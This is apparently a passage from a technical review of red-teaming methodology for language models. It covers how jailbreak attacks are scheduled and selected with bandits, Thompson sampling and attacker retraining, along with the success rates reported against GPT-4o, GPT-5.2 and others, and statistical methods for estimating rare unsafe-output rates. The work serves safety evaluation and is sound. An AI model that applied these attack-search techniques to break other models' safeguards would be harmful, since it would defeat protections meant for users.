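| Request in a little-tested language | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.90 | unsafe | safe |
| Everyday question | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.15 | safe | safe |

A success-seeking rule selects the known jailbreak because it has the highest predicted score. The disagreement rule selects the request in the little-tested language, as would level-set rules, which select prompts whose bounds lie on both sides of a threshold. None of these rules selects the everyday question.

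That omission can be serious if there are many such questions. Suppose the score is the chance that a single run fails, and the pool contains 3,000 prompts like the known jailbreak and 88,000 like the everyday question. Running every prompt once would produce about 2,700 failures from the jailbreaks and 4,400 from the everyday questions. A team that wants failures quickly should still start with the jailbreaks, which fail 18 times as often per test, but it will have a very incomplete picture of where failures occur.

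Other rules combine the prediction and the standard deviation. An upper-confidence-bound rule tests the prompt with the highest upper bound, which is also the bound used for the pessimistic estimate. If the bound is set two standard deviations above the prediction, the rule picks the known jailbreak, whose bound is 0.94, over the little-tested language, whose bound is 0.90. At three standard deviations, it picks the little-tested language, with a bound of 1.10 against 0.96. Thompson sampling draws a random score from each prompt's predicted distribution and tests the prompt with the highest draw. If the distributions are bell curves, it picks the jailbreak about 98 percent of the time, the little-tested language about 2 percent, and the everyday question almost never.

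An ε-greedy rule usually picks the prompt with the best prediction and otherwise picks one at random. Here ε is the share of random choices, not an error rate. If 10 percent of choices are random, the everyday question gets about 3 percent of the tests. Of these rules, only ε-greedy gives every prompt a fixed minimum chance of being tested, which importance-weighted active learning requires.

Bayesian red teaming, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early use of such predictions on language models. It learns from past results which prompts in a fixed pool are likely to cause failures, and uses Bayesian optimisation to pick the next ones. With the same number of queries, it found more failures, and more varied ones, than the baselines did. Bayesian optimisation uses uncertainty to find high scores, so this result is evidence that the method helps find failures, not that it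 helps learn the boundary.

### Following past success

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trains ten small attack generators, each for a different style, and uses a bandit algorithm to choose which one writes the next prompt. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and tries to get as many successes as possible. Here, a success is a response that a small version of Llama Guard classifies as unsafe.

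One of their two algorithms is an upper-confidence-bound rule, which scores each style by its success rate so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the style gets more tries. After 100 tries in total, a style with 60 successes in 80 tries would score 0.75 + 0.34 = 1.09, and a style with 2 successes in 5 tries would score 0.40 + 1.36 = 1.76. The algorithm would therefore use the less-tested style next, even though its success rate is lower.

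The researchers tested this on a fifth of AdvBench's 520 harmful instructions. With ten tries per instruction on GPT-4o, the upper-confidence-bound version succeeded on 93.3 percent of instructions, compared with 82.4 percent for Atoxia, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. With one try, Atoxia succeeded on 48.2 percent and the upper-confidence-bound version on 29.8 percent.

Learning may contribute little to the result at ten tries. Ten independent tries that each worked 29.8 percent of the time would produce at least one success 97 percent of the time. By the same calculation, Atoxia should have reached 99.9 percent, so its tries probably tended to fail on the same instructions. Much of Red-Bandit's advantage could come from having ten different styles. Comparing the bandit with a random choice among the same ten styles would measure how much it adds.

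The AdvBench figures also come from a crude judge, which counted a response as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. Ziakas and colleagues took the baselines' figures from the Atoxia paper rather than rerunning those methods. On HarmBench, where a trained classifier judged responses, the results with ten tries were mixed. The ε-greedy version succeeded on 69.0 percent of requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, against 20.0 percent for the best baseline, but on only 53.5 percent of requests to a Qwen model of the same size, against 73.3 percent for the best baseline.

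*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) isolates the choice of test much better, because all its methods draw on the same 30 attacks. For each harmful request, the team may make up to five attempts and stops at the first success. The researchers compared four ways of ordering the attacks:

- by their success rates on an earlier set of 50 requests;
- by a ranking from GPT-4o, which also reads descriptions of the attacks, the request and the target;
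- by Thompson sampling, which starts from the old success rates and updates them after each request;
- by the GPT-4o ranking, adjusted for results on the requests so far.

The Thompson sampler treats the old success rate as a small imaginary record of tests. An attack that used to work 60 percent of the time starts with 4 successes and 3 failures, for an expected success rate of 57 percent. Ten failures in a row bring the record to 4 successes and 13 failures and lower the expected rate to 24 percent. Because the imaginary record is short, the sampler can quickly abandon an attack that no longer works.

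The table shows the percentage of requests to GPT-5.2 on which some attack succeeded within five attempts. In the last column, the schedulers start without old success rates, so the plain ordering by past success becomes random.

| Ordering | No added defence | Llama Guard added | No added defence, no old rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rate | 77.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o ranking | 79.0 | 28.0 | 55.0 |
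| Thompson sampling | 77.6 | 25.4 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o ranking with feedback | 79.8 | 34.6 | 61.0 |

Feedback makes almost no difference when the old success rates still apply, but it helps when a new filter changes which attacks work. With Llama Guard in place, the top-ranked attack dropped out of the top ten, and the seventh-ranked attack became the most effective. The largest gain comes when the team has no history, which is roughly the case when it tests a new kind of target. Thompson sampling then raises the figure from 19 to 64 percent.

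The methods also differ in how many tokens they use. On GPT-5.2 without an added defence, the fixed ordering used about 3,500 tokens per request on attacks. Thompson sampling used about 2,400 and needed no language-model calls to choose the order. The GPT-4o ranking with feedback also used about 2,400 on attacks, but almost 11,900 more on ranking. A cache supplied about 90 percent of the ranking's input tokens, which lowers their price, but a team with cheap attacks could still spend more on choosing tests than on running them.

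A drawback of Thompson sampling is that its results depend on the order in which requests arrive. Over five orders, its success rate within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the target and defence. The GPT-4o ranking with feedback varied by at most 2 points. Differences of a point or two between schedulers in a single run are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

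These experiments measure only success. Because testing stops at the first success, the team never learns which of the remaining attacks would also have worked on that request. The Thompson sampler tracks uncertainty, but it runs few tests of an attack that is almost certainly mediocre, even when it is unclear whether the attack's success rate is above or below some threshold.

The fixed limit of five attempts matters as much as the shared attacks, because a method that looks better without a limit may only have searched for longer. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that methods for attacking a model over several turns differ widely in how much they depend on retries, restarts and extra turns. To compare them fairly, it also tested them with at most three retries per turn, no restarts and ten interactions in total.

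### Changing the target to get variety

A prompt generator trained on its own successes tends to produce variations of prompts that have already worked. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) counter this by also training the target model. They train a small language model to write prompts and reward it when a safety classifier labels the target's response harmful. At regular intervals, they train the target to refuse the successful prompts collected so far, reset the attacker to its original weights, and train it again.

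In the three-prompt example, this training would push the known jailbreak's score towards zero. A success-seeking rule would then move on to the prompt in the little-tested language without using standard deviations. It would reach the everyday question only after the target had learned to handle nearly every prompt with a higher score.

Yun and colleagues added their method, Active Attacks, to a GFlowNet, a training method that aims to sample many kinds of successful prompt instead of the single best one. A target trained to refuse the plain GFlowNet's prompts still gave harmful responses to 31.28 percent of the prompts from Active Attacks, while a target trained to refuse the Active Attacks prompts gave harmful responses to only 0.07 percent of the plain GFlowNet's prompts. This is good evidence that the new prompts cover what the old ones covered and a good deal more. Their headline result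 is a rise in success rate from 0.07 to 31.28 percent, but the figures come from different targets, so they don't show that the attacks became over 400 times as effective against any one model.

The comparison kept the budget nearly equal. Both methods got the same number of rewards, and retraining the target added 1 hour 18 minutes, or 6 percent, to a run of about 22 and a half hours. In a test using attacks from all the methods in the study, the four small target models resisted an average of 99.7 percent after training on prompts from Active Attacks, compared with 91.0 percent after training on prompts from the plain GFlowNet. However, the safety classifier that supplied the rewards also graded the final responses, so a prompt that fooled the classifier would count as a success in both the rewards and the final grading.

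Variety is also hard to measure. It is usually measured by the distance between prompts' embeddings, but Yun and colleagues noticed that prompts could be far apart by this measure and still fall mostly into a few categories of harm, so they added a measure based on the categories. By that measure, variety grew over about five rounds of retraining and then levelled off.

Although its name refers to active learning, the method doesn't estimate uncertainty, so its results are evidence about diversity, not about the disagreement rule. It also requires retraining the model between rounds, which an outside team can't do with a commercial chatbot. A developer can, but the failures found in later rounds come from patched versions of the model, so the developer can use them for training but can't combine them to estimate the original model's failure rate.

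### Disagreement across targets and judges

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between verdicts to decide which attacks to revise. The team built a large collection of multi-turn attacks by running each generated conversation on five target models and having several judges grade the responses. If the success rate across all target-judge pairs was high enough, they kept the conversation and used it to train the next generator. If the rate was lower but the verdicts had a high standard deviation, another language model rewrote the conversation and the team tested it again. They discarded the rest, along with any conversation that had drifted from its original purpose.

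The signal is simpler than it looks. When every verdict is 0 or 1, the standard deviation depends only on the success rate *p*:

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p))

The standard deviation is 0.5 when half the verdicts are "harmful", 0.4 when a fifth are, and 0.3 when a tenth are. Choosing conversations with a high standard deviation therefore favors those that already succeed fairly often, but not often enough to keep. The standard deviation doesn't show whether the targets or the judges differ. With five targets and two judges, five harmful verdicts out of ten could mean that one judge flagged every response and the other flagged none. They could also mean that two targets clearly failed and the judges split over a third. Rewriting the attack makes sense only if the targets differ.

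Song and colleagues can score a conversation only after running it, as with the disagreement score from twelve language models. They can therefore use the score to choose what to rewrite, but not what to run.

The collection grew from 2,201 conversations to 10,389. Its success rate was up to 34.6 percent higher than the next-best collection's on GPT-4.1-mini, and up to 54 percent higher on a small DeepSeek model. These results compare whole collections, so they don't isolate the effect of how the researchers chose what to rewrite. The researchers also kept only conversations that had worked on their target models, which would raise the success rate however they made that choice.

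### Comparisons at an equal budget

A direct test of the disagreement rule would compare it with a success-seeking rule and random selection, using the same candidates, target, judge and number of tests for each. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for red-teaming.

*SynAct* (2026) reports the closest experiment, on language-model agents that learn from a stronger model's advice. The experiment varies only the rule for choosing which of the agent's decisions to ask the stronger model about.

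| Decisions chosen | Gain over the original agent, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Those where the choice of action makes most difference to the outcome | 12.5 |
| Random ones | 8.2 |
| Those where the choice makes most difference to success or failure | 6.9 |
| Those where the agent's own choices vary most | 6.8 |

The rule based on variation alone did slightly worse than random choice. The paper's explanation is that an agent often chooses between two actions that have the same result, so advice about that choice is wasted. A red team could similarly waste tests on prompts that its classifiers disagree on but the target model always declines.

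The rule based on success or failure had a different weakness, because it had no useful signal on tasks where every attempt failed. A success-seeking red team has the same problem until it finds its first safety failure.

At most, these numbers show that disagreement doesn't automatically beat random selection. In the final version of the training procedure, *SynAct* found no distinguishable difference between the four rules after one round. The agents were also trying to complete tasks, and the budget covered advice instead of labels.

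Choosing tests by uncertainty works better when the goal is to measure scores accurately. *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* sends more queries to the responses whose scores vary most when the same judge scores them repeatedly. For example, suppose there are 100 queries to divide among ten responses, and the scores have a variance of 0.25 for one response and 0.01 for each of the others. With ten queries per response, the standard error for the high-variance response is about 0.16. Allocating queries in proportion to variance gives that response about 74 of them and brings the standard error to about 0.06 for every response.

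The variances are unknown, so the method estimates them as it goes. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded model responses, it had a significantly lower worst-case error than an equal split. By contrast, a learner used to find a boundary can waste most of its labels on noisy prompts.

### How long to pursue one attack

A prompt that produces a safe response on the first try may produce an unsafe one on the twentieth, so the team also has to decide how many times to try each prompt. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) uses a method from medical statistics for estimating how long patients survive when some leave the study early. The "survival time" of a prompt is the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one. If the team stops after 50 safe responses, it knows only that the survival time is longer than 50.

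A red team can choose when to stop sampling responses, unlike medical researchers, who can't choose when a patient leaves a study. The method therefore plans how many responses each prompt will get within a total budget. It then predicts a lower bound for new prompts, such as "at least 200 responses before an unsafe one", with a guarantee on how often such bounds hold. Once the team has fitted the model, it can predict a bound for a new prompt without sampling more responses from the target.

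*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) applies this approach to multi-turn attacks, allocating the budget dynamically. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) develops a related method for tasks that arrive one at a time. Before an agent starts a task, the method predicts an upper bound on the number of interactions it will need. Checking the bound requires letting the agent continue until it succeeds or reaches the bound, which takes too many resources to do for every task.

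The solution is to continue each task with a known probability and weight the results by the inverse of that probability, as in importance-weighted active learning. With a bound of 20 interactions and an average budget of 5 per task, the team can follow about one task in four to its bound. If 8 percent of tasks take longer than predicted, the team will observe this for about 2 percent of tasks. Counting each of those four times gives an estimate of 8 percent on average.

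Maor Lotan and colleagues choose the probabilities to bring the share of correct bounds closer to a target, such as 90 percent. On software engineering, retrieval and instruction-following tasks, their method came closer to its target than a calibrated baseline and gave tighter bounds. They didn't test it on attacks, but a similar bound could help a red team decide how many turns to give an attack. The method is guided by the likely error in the team's own predictions, so it makes those predictions more reliable but does not look for the prompts most likely to fail.

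### What the instructions ask for

Every selection rule chooses among candidate tests that somebody requested. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much the request matters. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions ranged from a single line with no definition of harm to several hundred words of rules, strategies and examples. They then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions.

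The researchers started with five sets of instructions from real exercises and had a language model revise each one for three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. For each kind, one version named only the general area, another named a narrower category, and a third added a specific harm within that category. This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each set and refined them with the same algorithm against five target models, for 22,500 attacks. Removing faulty responses left 20,812 to analyse.

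| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| General area of harm only | 18.3% |
| Narrower category | 16.1% |
| Category and specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

Some differences are larger than those between the averages. When the instructions asked for physical harm in general, 13.9 percent of attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest target, succeeded. When they named a narrower category or a specific harm, about 5 percent did, probably because the model refuses explicit requests about the most dangerous subjects. For psychological harm, across all five targets, the most specific instructions led to the highest success rate, 22.7 percent.

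Feffer and colleagues also compared how much the instructions and the target affected success. In their statistical model, a typical change of target multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by 1.24. From a success rate of 17 percent, those changes would raise it to about 21 and 20 percent, respectively. A team that finds few failures may therefore have asked red-teamers to look for the wrong harms, and a low success rate can't rule out harms they weren't asked to look for.

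The evidence is strongest for the kind and specificity of harm, which the researchers varied deliberately. Examples and definitions were part of the five original sets of instructions, so their apparent effects could reflect other differences between those sets. The main patterns recurred when a more capable model was the attacker or the target. But all the attackers were language models, and people might respond differently to the same instructions.

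The instructions shape both the pool and its distribution before any selection rule is applied. The gap between instructions with and without examples was 7.3 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst schedulers on undefended GPT-5.2 was 2.8 points when the schedulers had old success rates to work from. The two experiments measured success differently, but someone comparing selection rules could easily mistake the effect of a rewritten instruction for that of a better rule.

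## Estimating failure rates from targeted tests

Suppose a team takes a large random sample of user prompts and sorts it into three regions with its pessimistic and optimistic estimates. The true failure rates, which the team doesn't know, are:

| Region | Share of prompts | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimates disagree | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Both say safe | 85% | 0.1% | 1% |
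| Both say unsafe | 5% | 90% | 68% |

The overall failure rate is 0.10 × 20% + 0.85 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 6.6 percent. If the team tests only where the estimates disagree, about 20 percent of its tests will fail, which is about three times the rate users would encounter. Running more of these tests would make the 20 percent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the overall rate.

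*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about automated red-teaming in general. Steering the search towards prompts that elicit failures finds extreme ones, but the results no longer give the probability of a failure under any distribution chosen in advance.

Targeted tests can even be wrong about whether a failure will become more or less common with a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared two ways of predicting this for different kinds of disallowed content. One used prompts that had caused failures in earlier models. The other took a uniform sample of past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write the next response. When the rate in actual use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the uniform sample predicted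 the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, while the prompts from past failures did so only 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that uniform sampling can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest oversampling the conversations where failures are more likely and then correcting for the bias this introduces.

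### Weighting each result

The correction is possible if the team chooses its tests at random and knows the probability π of testing each prompt. Let *y* be 1 if a prompt fails and 0 if it doesn't. For a pool of *N* prompts, the inverse-probability-weighted estimate, which statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is

estimated failure rate = (1/N) · (sum of y/π over the tested prompts)

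Importance-weighted active learning uses the same weights, 1/π. Each failing prompt in the pool contributes 1/π with probability π and nothing otherwise, so it contributes 1 on average, and the estimate is unbiased.

Weighting the test results works only if every prompt that might fail has a positive chance of being tested. The plain disagreement rule gives 90 percent of the prompts in the example no chance of being tested, so no weighting can account for failures among them.

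A tiny chance satisfies the condition but makes the estimate erratic. If the team decides independently whether to test each prompt, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N²) · (sum of (1 − π)/π over all failing prompts)

In a pool of 100,000 prompts, the agreed-safe region has 85,000 prompts and 85 failures, which add 0.085 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If the team tests each of these prompts with probability 1 percent, it runs about 850 tests and estimates that contribution with a standard error of 0.09 percentage points. At a probability of 0.01 percent, it runs only about eight or nine tests. More than 99 percent of the time, it finds no failures and its estimate is slightly too low. When it does find one, that failure counts as 10,000 failures and adds 10 percentage points to the estimate.

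The formula also estimates the failure rate in the pool, which equals the rate in use only if the pool represents real traffic. If an attack generator wrote the prompts, the team would have to multiply each result by the ratio of the prompt's frequency in real traffic to its frequency in the pool. The team can rarely calculate that ratio, which is probably close to zero for most generated attacks.

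### Dividing the budget among regions

Some of the variance comes from chance differences in how many tests each region receives. Stratified sampling removes this part by fixing those numbers in advance. The team tests random prompts within each region, multiplies each region's measured failure rate by that region's share of the pool, and adds the results.

Let *W* be a region's share, *p* its failure rate and *n* its number of tests. The standard deviation of its labels is σ = √(p(1 − p)), and the variance of the overall estimate is

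sum of W²σ²/n over the regions

One more test in a region lowers this by about W²σ²/n². If that reduction is larger in one region than in another, the team gains by moving a test to it. At the best allocation the reductions are therefore equal, which means that *n* is proportional to W × σ. This is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. For 1,000 tests it gives:

| Region | W | σ | W × σ | Tests |
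|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimates disagree | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 489 |
| Both say safe | 0.85 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 328 |
| Both say unsafe | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 183 |

The disagreement region gets about 49 percent of the budget, nearly five times its share of the prompts. The agreed-safe region gets a third because it is large. With this allocation, the standard error of the overall failure rate is 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.78 for 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the whole pool. Random sampling would need about 9,200 tests to reach the same standard error.

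The allocation depends on the failure rates the team is trying to measure, so the team must guess them first. Fairly bad guesses are tolerable. If the team guesses that the agreed-safe rate is 0.001 percent, a hundred times too low, it runs only 47 tests there and the variance is 2.8 times the minimum. If it guesses 10 percent, a hundred times too high, it runs 823 tests there and the variance is 2.7 times the minimum. In both cases the estimate is still unbiased and considerably more precise than with simple random sampling.

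If the team instead guesses zero for the agreed-safe region, it would run no tests there and count the region's contribution as zero. If the true rate there were 1 percent, the overall rate would be 7.35 percent, but the team would typically report 6.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 6.2 to 6.8. This interval is misleadingly narrow because it doesn't account for the error in the team's guess about the untested region.

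A pilot can easily produce this mistake. At the true failure rate of 0.1 percent, a hundred random tests in the agreed-safe region have a 90 percent chance of finding no failures, which makes the measured standard deviation zero. Entering a deliberately high failure rate is safer. Assuming 1 percent instead of 0.1 raises the variance by about 32 percent, a modest increase that keeps some tests in the region. The full run has a milder version of the same problem, since its 328 tests in this region will find no failures 72 percent of the time. When that happens, the team should use an upper limit for the region's failure rate, as in the audit of agreed-safe prompts, instead of treating the rate as zero.

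### Active testing

If the team has a separate prediction for every prompt, it can target tests more finely than three regions allow. In active testing, a surrogate model, which usually takes less compute to run than the target, predicts the target's loss on each prompt. The loss can be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, or a graded measure of error. The evaluator then draws prompts at random, with higher probabilities for those with larger predicted losses.

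*Active Testing* (2021) found that simply averaging the losses on these prompts clearly overestimated the model's error. Its correction is LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, which multiplies each loss by a weight *v* before averaging. For the *m*-th of *M* tests from a pool of *N*,

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1)

where *q* is the probability with which the evaluator picked that prompt from those remaining. If every remaining prompt was equally likely, *v* is 1. With 1,000 tests from a pool of 100,000, a prompt picked first at ten times the uniform probability gets a weight of 0.11, and one picked at a tenth of it gets 9.9. The weights move towards 1 as the tests cover more of the pool, because there is less left for them to represent.

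According to *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), LURE has strictly lower variance than random sampling if the selection probabilities are exactly proportional to non-negative losses. The losses aren't known beforehand, so the gain depends on how well the surrogate predicts them. The picks also have to be random. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) points out that LURE loses its guarantee if the evaluator always takes the highest-scoring prompt. A red team that works down a ranked list of contested prompts therefore loses the guarantee.

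Scores that suit learning may not suit estimation. In *Active Testing*, mutual information, a popular score in active learning, did worse than predictive entropy, which measures all the uncertainty in a prediction. Mutual information ignores uncertainty that more labels can't reduce. If every plausible classifier predicts that a group of prompts fails half the time, more labels won't improve that prediction, but the results still vary, and that variation affects an estimate of the overall failure rate. The disagreement rule also ignores this variation.

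Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. Their surrogate is another language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and they never retrain it. A model with 7 billion parameters could guide tests of one with 70 billion, and they could choose the tests without first running the target on the whole pool. Across four text-classification datasets, four versions of the target and up to 400 labels, the method reduced squared estimation error by a median of 32 percent. Squared error normally falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels, so this is roughly equivalent to needing a third fewer labels.

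Active testing did worst when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate chose tests from a set of film reviews, because of bad labels. The researchers inspected the 45 reviews on which the target had the highest loss and found that 75 percent were mislabeled. Removing high-loss reviews solved the problem. A red team can't clean its data this way, because a surprising unsafe verdict may be either the judge's mistake or the kind of failure the team is looking for, and someone has to read the response to find out.

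Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that LURE no longer beat random sampling when models wrote out full answers. They attribute this to LURE's weights. If the surrogate is confident about a question that the target gets wrong, the evaluator rarely picks that question but gives it a large weight when it does.

The method groups questions into strata instead. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Questions whose answers don't differ form one stratum, and the rest go into four strata of equal size. To allocate tests, the method replaces *p* in √(p(1 − p)) with the average share of answers that match the most common one, and adds a constant of 0.75 so that no stratum gets too few tests.

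| Benchmark | Labels with random sampling | Labels with strata | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (images and text) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

In a closer analysis on MMLU-Redux, the method's squared error averaged 83.7 percent of random sampling's. Using the true standard deviations instead of guesses would have lowered this only to 82.8 percent. The improvement is far smaller than the ninefold gain in the three-region example, and most of the difference must come from the strata, which separate right answers from wrong ones much less sharply than those regions separate safe prompts from unsafe ones.

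Neither paper measures safety failures. One of Berrada and colleagues' datasets tests whether a classifier recognises hate speech, not whether a chatbot produces it. Liu and colleagues chose questions with checkable answers to keep grading errors out of the results. They also add a constant of 0.75 to √(p(1 − p)), which would be too large for rare failures. Since √(p(1 − p)) is at most 0.5, no prompt can be more than 1.67 times as likely to be tested as any other. In the three-region example, Neyman allocation tests contested prompts at almost 13 times the rate of agreed-safe ones, and adding the constant would multiply the variance by 2.4.

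*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) includes a safety example with 568 conversations in which experts had marked whether an AI assistant's behaviour posed a security risk. The true rate was 52.5 percent, but an automatic judge's verdicts gave 65.5 percent, an overestimate of 13 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference runs the judge on every conversation and uses a smaller set of expert labels, here 100, to estimate and subtract the judge's average error. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts', which should make the variance of the estimate almost 30 percent lower than with the 100 expert labels alone. However, 52.5 percent is far higher than the rates of the rare failures that matter most in a well-defended model.

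### Failures too rare for ordinary sampling

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, would take about 10 million random tests. They instead use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution *Q* that favours failures rather than from *P*, the distribution of inputs in ordinary use. Each result is then weighted by the input's probability under *P* divided by its probability under *Q*. They learn *Q* in rounds, shifting it each time towards the inputs that failed, and include some draws from *P* in the mix. If those make up a tenth of all draws, no weight can exceed 10.

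On mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers, this method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. It did so well because the failures were concentrated. For one model and problem, 82 percent of them involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers also left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to study. The search needs a first failure to guide it, so an estimate of zero means only that it didn't find one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that importance sampling over inputs often returns such estimates for the rarest events.

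Stepwise methods can start without a failure if the team can grade how close each response comes to one. Suppose the worst tenth of responses score above 3. The team generates more prompts like the ones that produced them, keeping only those whose responses also score above 3, and the worst tenth of the new responses score above 5. If the team repeats the step with 5 as the cutoff and 30 percent of that batch reach the failure threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 percent. Eshra and colleagues used this approach with as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long output. They constructed their prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

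Failures can also be rare because a prompt only occasionally draws an unsafe response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable response was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but 74 percent drew at least one harmful response among 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request.

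To estimate these small probabilities with fewer responses, the researchers build an unsafe version of the target model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Small differences between the models compound over a long response. If the original model's probability is 1 percent higher at every token, the weight reaches about 7 after 200 tokens. To limit this, the researchers blend the two models or let the unsafe one write only the opening. This also ensures that any response the original could give remains possible.

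The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 responses would have only a 5 percent chance of including one such failure. But the reference figures came from 10,000 responses per request, so they can't confirm the method's estimates of one in a million or less. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which an outside red team testing a commercial chatbot doesn't have. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the altered model by repeatedly shifting the sampling budget towards unfinished responses that look likely to turn harmful. However, they use the target's internal representations to recognise those responses.

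### Proven bounds

An estimate can be wrong by an unknown amount, so a team may sometimes prefer a guaranteed bound. For repeated responses to one prompt, the standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. If no response is harmful, its upper limit is calculated almost the same way as in the audit of agreed-safe prompts. Lowering that limit to one in a million at 99 percent confidence would take over 5 million safe responses. The lower limit stays at zero until a harmful response appears.

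*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a better lower bound. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its possible responses form a tree. The algorithm searches this tree for harmful openings, using a vector from the model's activations to steer towards them. If it finds a harmful opening whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2, the model produces that opening with probability 0.001. Adding up the probabilities of such openings, without counting any response twice, gives a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful response. If the vector is poor, the search finds less and the bound is weaker but still valid.

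The proof covers one prompt at a time, defines harm by the judge's verdicts, and assumes that a response with a harmful opening stays harmful however it continues. A lower bound of this kind can prove that a model is more dangerous than a developer claims, but it cannot prove that the model is safe.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, and models how the highest probabilities rise as the set grows. If one prompt in *n* has an elicitation probability above *p*, the method assumes that −log(−log *p*) increases linearly with log *n* when *n* is large. It fits a line to the ten highest values and extends it to larger *n*.

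Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 100,000. The base-10 exponent rises from −6 to −5 as *n* goes from 100 to 1,000, and under this rule every further tenfold increase in *n* multiplies it by 5/6. The highest probability expected among 100,000 prompts is then about 10 to the power −3.5, or 1 in 3,000.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, fitting the forecasts on up to 1,000 prompts and checking them on up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. To save time, most experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence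 or keyword, which leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled full responses, the forecasts were right in 75 percent of cases about whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

The paper also applied these forecasts to its budget problem, the choice between a cheaper prompt generator (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and a more expensive one (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Using 100 to 1,000 prompts from each, the forecasts picked the right generator in 63 percent of 223 settings, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right in 54 percent. Accuracy rose to 79 percent when the choice mattered more because the two generators' best prompts differed by a factor of more than 100. That is useful because a team has to choose a generator anyway, though it would still choose the wrong one in about one in five of these cases.

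### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

An attacker can also repeat the same kind of attack until it works. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in *N* attempts from results for a smaller number *n*. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, that attempts are independent, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the share of requests that still hold out then falls in proportion to N^(−α), where α describes how many requests have a very low chance of success. This gives

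success after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n attempts) · (n/N)^α

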